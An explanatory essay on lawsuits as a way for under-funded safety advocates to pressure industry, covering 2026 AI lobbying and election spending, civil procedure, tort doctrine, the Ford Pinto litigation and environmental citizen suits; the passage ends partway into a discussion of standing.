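# Litigation as an equalizer for outspent technology safety advocates

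## How lawsuits can make up for a lack of money

People who want an industry to make its products safer can ask a legislature or an agency for a rule, or they can go to court. In the United States, they have often sued carmakers, polluters and the makers of asbestos and cigarettes, and more recently companies that run AI chatbots. Most of these are tort suits. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The person who sues, called the plaintiff, usually seeks compensation from the person or company being sued, called the defendant. Some statutes also let private parties sue to enforce a public rule, and in those suits the plaintiff more often seeks an order to comply.

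### Money in politics and access to courts

AI safety advocates do have less money than the industry, but election spending is not the best measure of the gap. The main industry network in the US midterms of November 2026 was Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates) that wants light regulation. It started with about $100 million, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Yet Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) counts only $27.9 million of industry spending on candidates by November 6, against $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) puts Leading the Future's spending at $36.0 million, apparently because it includes $8.2 million spent against candidates. Some of the money for stricter rules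 comes from inside the industry. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, the largest network on that side. Guardrails Alliance, a group that tech workers back, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, by Gage's count. The Democrats whom Public First backed won and its Republicans mostly lost, while all ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and a similar group campaigned against lost. Most of those ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so nobody can say how much the spending affected the results.

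Lobbying also continues between elections, and it is expensive. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and about $37 million since the start of 2024, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent another $5.9 million in the same quarter, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", given the election totals and the fact that some of the companies lobby for more oversight. But an advocacy group with a handful of staff cannot match a permanent lobbying operation.

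A legislature can ignore anyone. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI by October 2026, and nothing obliged a committee to hold a hearing on any of them. A bill has to get through committee, pass two chambers and usually win the president's signature. Its opponents need to stop it at only one of those points, and then do so again when the sponsors bring it back. Campaign money also works over the long run. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how AI donors copied the cryptocurrency industry's model of building up a large fund, using it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome rules, and giving to friendly candidates in both parties. Crypto committees spread small sums over candidates who were going to win anyway, as White explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), and much of their leverage rests on lawmakers' fear of them. Such a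 fund can keep lawmakers quiet even in races where it spends nothing. That fear can fade, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected it to weaken after the November results.

Anyone can file a complaint for a few hundred dollars. The defendant then has to respond within weeks or risk losing by default, and the judge has to rule. The judge may well rule that the plaintiff has no case, but must give a legal ground for that ruling, and the plaintiff can appeal. One family with a valid claim can therefore force a very large company to answer in court, though the family may not be able to afford the years of litigation that follow.

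### The stages of a civil case

The complaint sets out the facts, the legal wrong they amount to and the remedy the plaintiff wants. It need not contain proof.

The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which often ends novel claims. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the law offers any remedy for them. Since two Supreme Court decisions, Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) and Ashcroft v. Iqbal (2009), a federal complaint must also contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. This is hard on plaintiffs whose evidence is in the defendant's files, because they must meet that standard before they can get access to the files. The defendant can also argue that the plaintiff lacks standing, meaning a personal stake in the case. Federal courts require an actual or imminent injury, so a general worry about a technology is not enough.

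If the case survives, the parties go through discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer written questions under oath. Lawyers also take depositions, which are sworn interviews of witnesses outside court. The side that holds the documents normally pays to find and review them, so a small plaintiff can impose large costs on a big company. But the plaintiff's lawyers also have heavy costs, since they must read the documents and hire experts to interpret them. Judges can refuse requests that are out of proportion to the stakes, and they issue protective orders that can keep documents from the public for years.

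After discovery, a defendant typically asks for summary judgment, a ruling that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on the evidence. Most cases that get past that point settle. A settlement is a contract in which the defendant pays and the plaintiff drops the claim, generally without any admission of fault and often on secret terms. About one in a hundred federal civil cases, or fewer, goes to trial. The plaintiff at trial has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

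If the plaintiff wins, the court grants a remedy, and the loser can appeal. Appellate judges look for errors of law and mostly leave the jury's view of the facts alone. Unlike a jury's verdict, their published rulings bind the courts below them, so an appeal in one person's case can change the law for everybody else.

### Fault, cause and remedy

Most tort plaintiffs allege negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and thereby injured them. Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into algebra in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss in that accident, then leaving the precaution out is negligent when

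B < P × L.

A $1,000 guard rail is required where it would remove a 1% chance of a $500,000 injury, because the expected loss of $5,000 exceeds the rail's cost. Juries do not really do this calculation, and they could hardly do it for a new technology, since the parties disagree about the probability of injury.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant caused the harm but not that the defendant was careless. Courts have long applied this rule to blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities, and they later extended it, with qualifications, to defective products.

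To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was a close and foreseeable enough result of that conduct for the law to count it. The first is hard to prove when an injury has many possible causes. If a hypothetical chemical raises the rate of some cancer by half, then 100 of every 150 exposed people who get that cancer would have gotten it anyway, so the chance that the chemical caused any particular case is one in three. A court that requires statistics like these to show that the chemical "more likely than not" caused each person's cancer will reject all 150 claims, although the chemical caused 50 of the cancers.

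Compensatory damages repay the plaintiff for losses such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish and deter, and they generally require something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages would seldom be lawful under the Constitution.

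An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It is the obvious remedy for a plaintiff who wants safety rather than payment, but it is hard to get. A federal plaintiff has to show an injury that money could not repair, and the judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. To get a preliminary injunction, which applies during the case, the plaintiff must also show that they will probably win.

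### What advocates get out of a suit

A lawsuit can yield money, documents, precedent and pressure for a rule, and the last three may matter more to an advocate than the money. The money compensates injured people and makes carelessness more expensive, even for firms that have never been in court, if their insurers have noticed the risk of similar claims. Documents can show what a company knew and when, as they did in the cases over asbestos, tobacco and PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals). Precedent means that later plaintiffs do not have to win the same argument again.

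It is harder to predict whether lawsuits will lead to new rules. A company that faces fifty different juries may come to prefer a single federal standard, and legislators who ignored a policy paper may respond to a verdict. But the company may also lobby the legislature for protection from lawsuits, and its money is an advantage in lobbying. Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). The timing does not prove that the losses caused the spending, but the spending does illustrate that defendants who lose in court can still turn to legislators.

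### Why repeat players tend to win

The richer side has advantages in court too, even though courts are open to everyone. The legal scholar Marc Galanter gave the classic explanation in "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974). He divided litigants into one-shotters, who go to court rarely, and repeat players, who handle the same kind of case repeatedly. In a lawsuit over a car crash, for example, the injured person is a one-shotter and the other driver's insurance company is a repeat player.

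Some of the insurer's advantages come from experience. Its staff can draft contracts and keep records with the next suit in mind. They have specialists on call and know the people who run the courthouse, and opponents believe their threats because they will be back next month. The insurer can also take risks that an injured person cannot sensibly take with the only claim they will ever have, because a company with ten thousand claims can lose many of them as long as it pays out less in total.

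Galanter argues that a repeat player can litigate to shape the law as well as to win the case. It settles the claims it expects to lose, so that no court rules on them, and fights the claims with favorable facts through every appeal. Over many years, the precedents come to favor it even if every judge is fair. A one-shotter has no reason to refuse a good settlement, because it is worth more to that person than a precedent that would help strangers.

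Galanter's article, which he subtitled "Speculations", is more an argument than a measurement. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues tested the argument in 1987 on a century of state supreme court decisions and found that the stronger party tended to do better, though not by a wide margin. That result is hard to interpret because, if Galanter is right, the cases that would have gone badly for repeat players were settled long before they could reach a supreme court.

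Marc Galanter doubted that better legal rules alone would do much for "one-shotters", people who rarely go to court. He had more hope for organizing them into groups that could plan for the long term. American legal practice has some devices that partly serve this purpose.

Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of the winnings, commonly about a third, and nothing if the client loses. The client needs no savings to sue, and the lawyer, who may bring hundreds of similar cases, is a repeat player on the client's behalf. But the lawyer is also investing in the case, and turns down claims that will not pay. These include nearly every suit that seeks only an injunction, because a court order to install a filter, for example, produces no money to share.

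Fee shifting, which makes the losing side pay the winner's lawyers, can cover the cost of some lawsuits. In the United States, each side ordinarily pays its own lawyers. In England and much of Europe the loser pays, which deters poor plaintiffs as well as those with weak cases. Congress has written a one-way version into many civil rights and environmental statutes, so that a winning plaintiff collects fees and a losing one ordinarily owes nothing unless the claim was frivolous. Defendants can avoid paying under statutes that require the plaintiff to have "prevailed" by giving in before any judgment, because the Supreme Court held in Buckhannon v. West Virginia (2001) that this does not count as prevailing.

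A coordinated proceeding places many similar suits before one judge for shared discovery and pre-trial rulings. In federal court, a panel of judges can order this under a 1968 statute. Each plaintiff keeps an individual claim, unlike in a class action, where one suit represents the whole class. A committee of plaintiffs' lawyers does the common work, and the other lawyers contribute to its cost from what they win. The judge often schedules a few bellwether trials, which are early trials of single cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

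### Whether a case is worth filing: an invented example

Sharing costs can decide whether a case exists at all. The figures here are invented. A lawyer considers a case with a 30% chance of a $6 million award, for a one-third fee. The expected fee is

0.30 × $6 million × 1/3 = $0.6 million.

Discovery against this defendant will cost $9 million. No plaintiff would file the case alone, however strong it is, and a defendant who knows this has no reason to offer a settlement.

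Now suppose that 30 people have the same kind of claim and their lawyers share the discovery. Each case carries $0.3 million of the common cost and adds $0.2 million of its own, for medical records, say, and an expert on that plaintiff's injury. The total is $0.5 million against an expected fee of $0.6 million, and the case is worth filing. In general, with n cases, shared costs D, separate costs c and an expected fee F, the condition is

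F > D/n + c.

Here n must exceed 9 / (0.6 − 0.2) = 22.5, so the cases all become viable once there are 23. The change is even larger for the defendant, which previously faced no suit and now faces expected awards of 30 × 0.30 × $6 million = $54 million.

The margin is thin. If the chance of winning drops from 30% to 25%, the expected fee falls to $0.5 million and the profit is gone, which is why defendants put so much effort into early motions that shave the odds. Nor do thirty cases spread the risk as well as thirty separate bets would, since one adverse ruling on a shared legal question can sink them all. (The example leaves out the usual agreement that the lawyer recovers expenses from the award, which would make filing somewhat more attractive.)

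### Liability or regulation

"Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, gives the standard answer to whether lawsuits are a good way to control a danger, which is a separate question from whether advocates can sue. It compares liability with regulation on four factors. Liability works through the threat of having to pay after harm occurs, while regulation sets standards beforehand that apply whether or not anyone gets hurt.

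Differences in knowledge are usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A company tends to know more than an agency about how risky its activity is and what a precaution would cost, and it has a reason to use that knowledge if it must pay for the harm. An agency without that knowledge will set standards too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Some hazards are exceptions because understanding them takes expensive research that no single firm would pay for.

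However, the threat of a judgment deters less when the harm would exceed what the injurer owns, and this problem is severe for catastrophes.

The chance that an injurer will escape suit also favors regulation. Victims may not know what injured them, the harm may appear decades later, or it may be spread across so many people that no one loses enough to sue. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an activity carries a 10% chance of a $1 million harm and that only one victim in four sues and wins. The expected harm is $100,000 but the expected liability is $25,000, so a firm that considers only its own costs will refuse a $40,000 precaution that would have removed the danger. In 1998, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued that correcting this shortfall is the proper use of punitive damages. If the one successful plaintiff in four collects $4 million, the firm's expected liability rises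 to $100,000 and it buys the precaution.

Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because the legal system spends money only when someone is hurt and sues, while an agency has to inspect even careful companies. This advantage shrinks when suits are slow and expensive, as suits over complicated technologies are.

The factors mostly favor liability for everyday accidents. They favor regulation, often alongside liability, for pollution and other hazards with scattered victims and very large losses. The comparison largely assumes that an agency is trying to set the right standard. Advocates who sue have often already failed to get an agency to do that, so litigation, though a mediocre tool, may be the only one they have.

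Shavell also thought that a firm that obeys the regulations should not automatically escape liability. An agency sets its standard for the typical firm, but some firms know they are more dangerous than that. If compliance were a complete defense, those firms would have no reason to do more than the standard requires.

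## 1916–1981: product liability reaches unsafe design

Over about sixty years, and with little help from legislatures, judges developed the rule that a carmaker must pay for injuries from an unsafe design. The rule is part of product liability, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries that defective products cause.

### Suing the manufacturer

In the nineteenth century, a person injured by a badly made product could usually sue only the seller they had bought it from. American judges followed an English decision, Winterbottom v. Wright (1842), in which the injured driver of a mail coach lost because he was not a party to the contract to maintain it. The judges made exceptions for poisons and a few other things they considered inherently dangerous. Carmakers sold to dealers, so under this rule only the dealer, who was unlikely to be the person injured, could sue a carmaker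 over a broken wheel.

Donald MacPherson was in his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo held for New York's highest court that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to anyone it can expect to use its product, if careless manufacture would make the product dangerous. Plaintiffs no longer needed a contract with the manufacturer, but they still had to prove negligence, which meant finding out what had gone wrong in its factory.

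The California Supreme Court removed that burden in Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a combined saw, drill and lathe, and a piece of wood flew out of it and hit him in the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had complained too late under the rules on warranties, which are promises that come with a sale. Justice Roger Traynor replied that the claim did not depend on a sale. He wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it markets a product knowing that users will not inspect it for defects, and a defect injures someone. Traynor had argued for this since 1944, when he wrote separately in a case about a soda bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. He thought manufacturers were better placed to foresee such hazards, and could insure against the cost and spread it over their customers.

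The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that writes influential summaries of the law, took up the idea in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts (1965). Under that section, anyone in the business of selling a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user must pay for the resulting injuries, even if the seller took all possible care. A Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it, but most state courts adopted section 402A over the next two decades, so plaintiffs in those states no longer had to persuade courts to accept strict liability.

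The drafters added a comment that "unreasonably dangerous" meant more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would contemplate. This made it harder for plaintiffs to win, because manufacturers could argue in defense that a product's danger was obvious. The California Supreme Court rejected the phrase in Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp. (1972). A bread-truck driver had gone through his windshield when a flawed metal catch broke and the bread trays slid forward. Justice Sullivan held that the driver had to prove that a defect caused his injury, but not that it made the truck unreasonably dangerous. On the same day, the court allowed a claim over a power mower with an unguarded hole that any buyer could see.

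### Designing for crashes

The catch in the bread truck had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it differed from what its maker intended, and a jury could compare it with a sound one. A design defect is a danger that is built into every unit of a product and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Because the jury has no sound unit for comparison, the plaintiff has to challenge the engineers' judgment.

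Carmakers also argued that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, and a federal appeals court in Chicago agreed in Evans v. General Motors (1966). Two years later, in Larsen v. General Motors, a federal appeals court in St. Louis disagreed. Erling Larsen had been driving a Chevrolet Corvair whose steering shaft ran almost to the front of the car, and a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism back into his head. The judges reasoned that collisions are a frequent and foreseeable result of driving, so a manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. General Motors did not have to build a crash-proof car, and it would be liable only for the harm its design caused beyond what the crash would have done anyway.

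After Larsen, a plaintiff could recover from a carmaker even if a drunk stranger had caused the crash. But such cases are expensive because the plaintiff needs engineers to reconstruct the collision and doctors to work out which injuries a better design would have prevented. Larsen was a negligence case, but other courts soon applied the same reasoning under strict liability, and the Chicago court abandoned Evans in 1977.

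### The two tests in Barker v. Lull

Courts still had no agreed definition of a defective design when Tobriner (1978) supplied one for the California Supreme Court in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*. Ray Barker had been lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader. When the load seemed to tip, he jumped off and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said that the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts blamed Barker's inexperience and said that a seat belt would have stopped an operator from getting out quickly. The jury found for the manufacturer, ten to two, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told the jurors to look for a product "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use".

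Under Barker, a design is defective if it fails either of two tests:

- **Consumer expectations.** The plaintiff proves that the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use.
- **Risk and benefit.** The plaintiff proves that the design was a proximate cause of the injury, and the manufacturer then fails to prove that the benefits of the design, on balance, outweigh its inherent danger.

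Under the risk-benefit test, jurors may consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the consumer. The test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, but jurors judge the product with hindsight, and a manufacturer can lose even if it behaved reasonably when it chose the design. Tobriner put the burden of proof on manufacturers because they are the ones who know what the alternatives were and what they would have cost. Only a few other states did the same. California judges still present the two tests as alternatives, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a page on the state's model jury instructions.

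Suppose a car hits a small car from behind at 30 miles per hour, and the small car's fuel tank, which sits behind the rear axle, bursts and burns the driver. Under the consumer-expectation test, jurors ask whether an ordinary driver would expect a car to catch fire in a collision at that speed. Most people would say no, and the plaintiff could win without proposing a better tank. At 70 miles per hour the test is much less help, because most people have no idea what a fuel tank should withstand.

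Under the risk-benefit test, the driver would show that the tank's position led to the burns. The carmaker would then have to defend that position, and would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. It might argue that a tank above the axle takes up luggage space and brings the fuel closer to the passengers, or that it would cause more injuries in other kinds of crash. A California appeals court had told trial judges to take that last possibility seriously in Self v. General Motors (1974).

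### The Pinto trial

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw in a six-month-old Ford Pinto when the car stalled in the middle lane of a California freeway. A Ford Galaxie that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind, and flames filled the Pinto. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw had severe burns over his whole body and lost parts of several fingers and of his left ear. He and Gray's family sued Ford.

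*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), the appeals court's opinion, contains the fullest account of the evidence, but it is one-sided because appellate judges must read the evidence in favor of the side that won at trial. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice president, wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The project was rushed, and the stylists fixed the shape of the car before the engineers had done the usual studies. That shape put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with 9 or 10 inches of crushable space, less than in any other American car. If a collision pushed the tank forward, exposed bolt heads on the axle's gear housing could pierce it.

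Ford had found the problem in its own crash tests. When engineers ran a production Pinto into a fixed barrier at 21 miles per hour, the filler neck tore away and a bolt head punctured the tank. Test cars with a rubber bladder inside the tank did not leak at that speed, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31 miles per hour. The fixes were inexpensive. A shield between the tank and the gear housing would have cost $2.35 a car, a nylon bladder $5.25 to $8, and a tank above the axle with a protective barrier $9.95. A $15.30 package of changes would have kept the tank safe when a car the size of the Galaxie hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

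The plaintiffs' main witness was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing program. He testified that the company's top managers knew about the tank and went ahead to save money. Copp said Ford had forced him out for speaking up about safety, while Ford blamed absences and poor work. Grimshaw's lawyers did not meet Copp until January 1977, more than four years after the crash. They also had a report that Ford managers had discussed in April 1971, before the company built Gray's car. The report recommended delaying protective "flak suits" or bladders for the tanks from 1974 until 1976. These would cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save $20.9 million across Ford's range.

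Ford argued that the Galaxie had been going so fast that any tank would have burst. It admitted that it would still owe compensation if the jurors decided that a defective carburetor had made the Pinto stall. But the claim for punitive damages depended entirely on the tank.

In February 1978, after a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. Compensation came to about $2.5 million for Grimshaw and $560,000 for the Gray family, after deductions for money already received from others. California law did not allow the family to claim punitive damages for Gray's death. The trial judge considered punitive damages of 44 times the compensation excessive, and told Grimshaw to accept $3.5 million in punitive damages or face a new trial. He accepted but later appealed against the cut, and Ford appealed against the whole judgment. Both appeals failed in 1981.

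Ford had argued that punitive damages require intent to hurt someone. Tamura held that conscious disregard of a probable injury is enough, because a manufacturer might otherwise find it more profitable to pay compensation than to fix a defect. Even so, $3.5 million equaled only about 31 hours' worth of Ford's 1976 profit of $983 million.

The jurors decided the Pinto design claim on consumer expectations alone, because the trial was nearly over when the California Supreme Court announced the risk-benefit test. They never had to weigh costs and benefits to find the car defective, although the case is the best-known one about corporate cost-benefit analysis.

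### What Ford's memo was for

The case is famous for a different document. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which appeared during the trial, accused Ford of selling cars in which it knew that hundreds of people would needlessly burn to death. Its prime exhibit was a memo in which Ford employees had compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of preventing the resulting fires. They assumed 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 burned vehicles, and put the benefit at

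(180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) ≈ $49.5 million.

The modification would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks:

12,500,000 × $11 = $137.5 million.

"The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), by UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz, rebuts the popular account that Ford sold the Pinto after calculating that paying victims would be cheaper than fixing it. Ford prepared the memo in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks. By then the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years and Lilly Gray had already died. The memo was about rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered vehicles from the whole industry. The $200,000 figure was NHTSA's own estimate of what a traffic death costs society, not what Ford expected to pay in court.

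Schwartz also found that the judge had kept the memo from the jury. Viscusi (2015) writes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that lawyers did use it in court, but Schwartz's account fits better with the appeals court's opinion, which cites Copp's testimony and the April 1971 report as evidence of Ford's motives. That report is less notorious than the memo but was worse for Ford, because it was about delaying fuel tank protection in Ford's own cars to save money. The popular story is wrong about which document the jurors saw, but they did have evidence that Ford had traded safety for savings.

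It is less clear whether anyone at Ford chose to sell a dangerous car. *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* (Lee and Ermann, 1999) uses company documents and interviews to argue that nobody did, and that the Pinto was a routine product of separate departments each doing its own job. That contradicts Copp, whom the jury evidently believed. The death toll was also lower than the magazine had suggested, and Anderson's *Road Kill* puts it at 27. Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall death rate was ordinary for a small car, although its record in rear-end fires was worse.

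The economist Viscusi objects to the memo's value of $200,000 per death, though not to companies doing such calculations. That figure mostly reflects lost income and leaves out what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. With everything else unchanged, the modification would have been worth its cost at any value above about $690,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation's more recent figure of $9.1 million is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices.

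He also doubts that jurors can judge these decisions fairly, because they compare an $11 part with the injured person in front of them. Judge Frank Easterbrook made the same point in a 1990 case about an escalator, writing that the plaintiff "presents himself as a person, not a probability". People who would have been hurt by the alternative design are not in the courtroom. Large awards may also lead companies to avoid writing things down. General Motors later told its staff to keep words such as "defect" and "safety" out of reports. Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits was a reason, though he concedes that nobody has shown it.

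### Recalls, penalties and who paid

Congress gave the federal government power over car safety in 1966, and in 1974 it required manufacturers to repair safety defects for free. In April 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group co-founded by Ralph Nader, asked NHTSA to recall the Pinto, based on lawyers' reports of three deaths and four serious injuries. According to the group's *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires*, the petition stalled until 1977, when Mother Jones drew on the group's files for its article and the agency opened an investigation. Ford agreed in June 1978 to recall 1.5 million Pintos. The group gives the Grimshaw verdict part of the credit, but the investigation had already been open for about five months, so the verdict can at most have added to the pressure on Ford to agree to a recall. Injury lawyers probably made more difference in 1974, when they told the group about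 their clients' crashes.

The recall put plastic shields and longer filler necks into cars already on the road, which the Grimshaw jury had no power to order, although six people died in Pinto fires between the announcement and the arrival of the parts. But the recall did not compensate people already injured, and the official penalties were tiny. The federal government could fine a carmaker at most $800,000 for a related series of violations. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide over the deaths of three young women in a Pinto, and the jury acquitted the company in 1980. The law professor Richard Epstein pointed out that year that a conviction would have carried a fine of only $30,000. Plaintiffs could also challenge a design that broke no federal rule, since the standard for rear-end collisions did not apply to the Pinto until the 1977 model.

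Taxpayers paid for the federal investigation. Grimshaw's side had to pay for a nationwide search for witnesses and a six-month trial, and if his lawyers had the usual contingency fee, they paid most of that themselves. Others had paid Grimshaw $325,000 by the end of the trial. A one-third fee on the roughly $6 million that Ford finally owed him would be $2 million, nine years after the crash. Tamura defended the punitive award partly on these grounds, noting that the first plaintiffs pay to uncover the misconduct and that later ones often win by building on that work. Ford paid the judgment and presumably passed some of its liability costs on to its customers.

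Nader had already used a different kind of lawsuit to make a carmaker fund safety advocacy. General Motors had hired detectives to look into his private life after he attacked the Corvair in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He sued for invasion of privacy, settled in 1970 for $425,000, and spent the money on consumer campaigns.

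## Since 1970: citizen suits under environmental statutes

Richard Grimshaw could sue Ford only because the fire had already injured him, and the jury could make Ford pay but could not order it to move the fuel tank. Congress created a different kind of lawsuit in the Clean Air Act of 1970. In a citizen suit, a statute lets private persons enforce a public rule against whoever breaks it. The plaintiffs have to prove that the polluter broke the rule, but not that it was careless or that the pollution made anyone ill. If they do, the judge can order the polluter to stop.

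The senators behind the provision expected that regulators would sometimes lack the staff or the will to enforce the law. Nearly every major federal environmental statute now has a similar provision, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

### How the provisions work

Section 304 of the Clean Air Act lets "any person", including associations and companies, sue anyone who violates an emission limit or builds a major source of pollution without the necessary permit. They can also sue the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it fails to do something Congress required, such as issuing a rule by a deadline. Section 505 of the Clean Water Act (1972) is nearly the same, except that the plaintiff must have an interest that the pollution affects or may affect.

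Plaintiffs must notify the polluter, the state and the EPA, and then usually wait 60 days before they file. The wait gives the polluter time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. Courts enforce these requirements strictly. In Hallstrom v. Tillamook County (1989), a couple who owned a dairy farm next to a county landfill had won at trial under a similar waste statute. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because they had not notified the state and the EPA before suing.

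A citizen suit cannot go ahead if the EPA or the state has already sued over the same violation and is "diligently prosecuting" the case. A warning letter from the regulator does not block a suit. Since 1987, an agency has also sometimes been able to block a citizen's claim for penalties under the Clean Water Act by pursuing its own penalties outside court.

A court can issue an injunction and impose civil penalties, but the penalties go to the US Treasury rather than to the plaintiffs. The Clean Water Act allowed penalties in citizen suits from the start. Under the Clean Air Act, citizens could get only an injunction until 1990, when Congress added penalties and let judges direct up to $100,000 of them to local projects that benefit health or the environment.

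A lawyer who took a citizen suit for a contingency fee would have no winnings to share. Lawyers instead rely on one-way fee shifting, which in these suits also covers expert witnesses. An advocacy group with a few staff attorneys can recover enough from one case to pay for the next, but it has to cover the costs for years and doesn't get them back if the case fails.

### Why so many of the cases are about water

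Most citizen suits against polluters have been about water, because the Clean Water Act makes polluters collect the evidence. A factory or sewage plant that discharges through a pipe into a river needs a permit, which usually sets numerical limits for each pollutant. The permit holder must test its own wastewater and report the results to the regulator, typically every month. These reports are public, and a responsible official must sign each one and commits a crime by lying in it.

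Liability is strict, so a plaintiff can often prove the violation by comparing the company's report with its permit. Some companies have argued in court that their own laboratories made mistakes, but judges have generally been unsympathetic to defendants who dispute figures they certified as accurate. A student with a list of permits can find a Clean Water Act violation in an afternoon, whereas Grimshaw's lawyers needed more than four years to find the Ford engineer who could explain the crash tests.

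Suppose a metal-plating plant's permit allows no more than 2.0 milligrams of copper per liter on any day, and the plant reports 3.1 milligrams per liter for March 12. That is one violation, for which a court could impose a penalty of up to $68,445. This has been the maximum per day for each violation since January 2025, and the EPA adjusts it for inflation.

Permits often limit the monthly average as well. Some appeals courts treat a breach of the monthly limit as a violation on every day of that month. If the plant's average for March was also too high, its maximum penalty for the monthly violation would be

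31 × $68,445 = $2,121,795.

Plaintiffs can generally claim for violations up to five years old, so a plant that often exceeds its limits can face a theoretical maximum penalty of tens of millions of dollars. Judges seldom impose penalties close to that maximum. They have to consider how serious the violations were, what the company saved by not complying, its record, its efforts to comply and its ability to pay. But the maximum still matters in settlement talks, because the company cannot be sure what penalty a judge would impose and usually has no real defense on liability.

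Few people used these provisions in the 1970s. Their use grew after 1981, when the EPA under Anne Gorsuch, President Reagan's appointee, referred far fewer cases to the Justice Department for prosecution. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with a large legal staff, began searching discharge reports for the worst violators. Smaller groups such as the Atlantic States Legal Foundation in Syracuse and a student-backed group in New Jersey did the same. They sent notices in batches, often with nearly identical complaints, and many companies settled once they saw their own discharge figures in the letter.

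Citizen suits were one of the few kinds of litigation in which advocacy groups became what Galanter called repeat players, while the companies they sued were often in court for the first time.

### What the Supreme Court did to the tool

Standing, or a personal stake in the case, has been the main obstacle. The leading decision, Sierra Club v. Morton (1972), came just before the Clean Water Act and did not involve a citizen-suit provision. The Sierra Club challenged federal approval of a $35 million Disney ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. It relied on its long-standing interest in conservation and chose not to claim that its members used the valley. The Supreme Court ruled against the club 4–3. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that damage to scenery and wildlife could count as an injury, but that the plaintiff had to be among those who suffered it.

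The club lost, but it easily fixed the problem by amending its complaint to say that its members hiked in the valley. Disney never built the resort, and in 1978 Congress added the valley to Sequoia National Park. Environmental groups have since routinely found members who fish, swim or live near the pollution and will say so under oath.

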